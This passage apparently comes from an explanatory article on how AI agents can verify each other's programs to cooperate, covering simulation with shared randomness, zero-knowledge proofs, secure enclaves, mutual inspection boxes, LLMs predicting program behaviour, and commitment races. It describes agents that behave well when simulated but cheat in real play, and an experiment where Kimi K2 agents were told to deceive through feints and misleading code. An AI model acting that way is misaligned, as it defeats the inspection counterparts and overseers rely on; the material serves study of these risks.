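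Cooper and his colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The list determines how many levels of simulation there will be, and each simulated program gets a shorter list, so the simulation eventually stops. The programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than the minimum the others can force on it. Cooper and his colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind cannot support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can.

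DiGiovanni and Clifton use a shared random signal in the same way for conditional disclosure. Their program usually simulates the others, then discloses and cooperates if they do. Occasionally it discloses and cooperates without checking. It can't detect how deep it is in the chain of simulations. A program that could might behave well in simulations and cheat in the real interaction.

The occasional unconditional cooperation leaves a small opening for cheats. By deviating, a player can gain at most

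u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100, this is about 2 when ε is 1% and about 11 when ε is 5%. A smaller ε is safer but makes the chain of simulations longer, which would be expensive if each one means running a large language model.

### Checking a secret without seeing it

Conditional disclosure requires an owner to show her agent's rules without revealing its secrets, and the other side needs to know that the rules it sees are genuine. The simplest approach is to build the agent in separate parts, so the owner can publish the strategy code and keep the private information in a sealed file. But as with the copied seller's agent, a rival who knows the strategy can test which secrets would best explain the agent's behaviour so far.

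A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, a buyer can publish a sealed version of his value, which he can't change later. To prove that the value is between $500 and $1,000, he shows that he can write two differences, the value minus 500 and 1,000 minus the value, with nine binary digits each. He seals each digit separately and proves that it is a 0 or a 1. A negative number can't be written this way, so neither difference is negative.

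Proofs about a large model take much more computation than proofs about a single number like this. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had computed a result correctly. Such a proof covers only one run of the model, so a rival would need much more evidence to know how the agent will behave in other situations.

An agent's files may also misrepresent what its owner wants. A buyer who values the licence at $900 could put $260 in his agent's briefing and then truthfully prove that the number in the briefing is between $250 and $500. Ali and colleagues have in mind evidence that somebody can verify independently, such as income, age or address.

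Secure hardware is faster than cryptographic proof. Some processors run a program in encrypted memory and use a built-in key to sign a statement that identifies the program. A counterpart who has read that program then knows he is dealing with the agent he inspected, provided he trusts the manufacturer and the key is safe. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which an owner who hosts her own agent has. She could use the key to sign a false statement about what the agent is running, so a cautious counterpart would want a neutral host.

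DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the agents inspect each other. Each owner puts a copy of her agent in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They report only the agreed outcome to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Cryptographic methods that let several computers work on data none of them can read might serve the same purpose.

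This would also help with the raid. If country 1's copy learns the location of the weak spot but the box reports only "strong, 80", country 1 never learns the location, so no one has to rely on a promise that it won't use the information.

Even an agreed outcome can reveal a secret. If the box sets the car's price at $13,000, the midpoint of the two limits, a seller whose minimum is $12,000 can work out that the buyer would have paid $14,000. That doesn't hurt the buyer in this sale, but it might in the next one. The seller would learn less if the box drew the price at random from the range acceptable to both.

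Finally, the other side must know that the code it has inspected will govern the agent's behaviour, which DiGiovanni and Clifton name as an obstacle. In a sale, the two sides could give a program control of the money and the title to the car, and the program would carry out the agreed outcome whether or not the original agents would have kept their word. For actions outside such a program's control, such as sending an army, a genuine copy of the code proves little unless the owner also can't replace or overrule the agent afterwards.

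### Language models that read each other's programs

No program can work out what every other program will do, so Lin and colleagues use a language model to read a program and estimate its behavior. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how accurate such estimates are on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

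They also removed the comments and class names, and in the hardest version replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
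| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the better models, so it isn't a reliable way for an owner to hide her agent's policy. Models were significantly worse at judging programs that randomise.

Whether reading creates trust can depend on whether the error rate is closer to 12% or 16%. Suppose Alice can read Bobble's program for free, always does so, and trusts it only if she thinks it will cooperate. If she misreads it with probability e in either direction, Bobble earns an average of 25(1 − e) by cooperating and 150e by defecting. Cooperation pays more only if e is below 1/7, or about 14%. At 12%, Bobble earns 22 by cooperating and 18 by defecting, but at 16% it earns 21 by cooperating and 24 by defecting. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. However, the test programs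 weren't written to fool the models, so error rates could be higher for programs that are.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents try to do this. Two agents running on Kimi K2 each wrote a program, the programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code, and each agent revised its program after reading the opponent's last version. Each match repeated this cycle ten times. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped, including through how their code looked.

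The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints. Yet they didn't score substantially more than their opponents in either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Agents with cooperative instructions relied heavily on countermeasures. These results are encouraging for mutual reading, but both sides used the same model, and a deceiver much more capable than its reader might do better.

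### Why agents might still fail to agree

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that two agents may aim for different ones. In the war example, one equilibrium gives country 2 a share of 70 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak, which leaves country 1 with 58 on average. Another gives country 2 80 if strong and 40 if weak, which leaves country 1 with 48. If country 1's device is set to enforce the first equilibrium and country 2's the second, each device detects a deviation and punishes it, so the countries always go to war and country 1 averages 38. Without any devices, country 1 averages 52 and fights only when country 2 is strong.

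Devices that accept several divisions would reduce this risk, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say agents will need either this sort of flexibility or prior agreement on a target. But flexibility weakens an agent's bargaining position, because the other side can insist on the division it likes best.

The same disagreement creates pressure to commit early. If country 1 can bind itself first, it can offer 70 if country 2 is strong and 30 if it is weak, and refuse anything else. If country 2 can bind itself first, it can demand 90 if strong and 50 if weak, which leaves country 1 no better off than war would. Country 1 gets 58 on average if it commits first and 38 if country 2 does, so being first is worth 20 to it, while avoiding the war is worth only 6 to both sides together. Each country therefore has a reason to commit before it can read the other's device, and if both do, they fight.

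It may also be too late to add these abilities once agents are in use. An agent's commitments may exist only implicitly in its neural network's weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it. Without that planning, one agent may be unable to confirm that the other's device meets its conditions, and it will then withhold its private information. Programs that judge each other by behaviour require less planning than programs that look for an exact match, but they still have to run each other and share a source of random numbers.

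Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, propose a way for agents to cooperate without reading each other. Each agent proposes its next action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment enforces their proposals. Otherwise, each acts as it likes. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents trained this way also did better than several alternatives in more complex games. An opaque agent can take part because it reveals only its proposed next action. But the method needs something that can enforce the plan, and it gives a strong country no way to prove its strength.

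Some owners may prefer agents that can't disclose anything. An unreliable agent is harder to identify when more of the other agents in a market can't prove their reliability. Its owner therefore has no reason to adopt a verification standard and benefits when other owners don't adopt one either.
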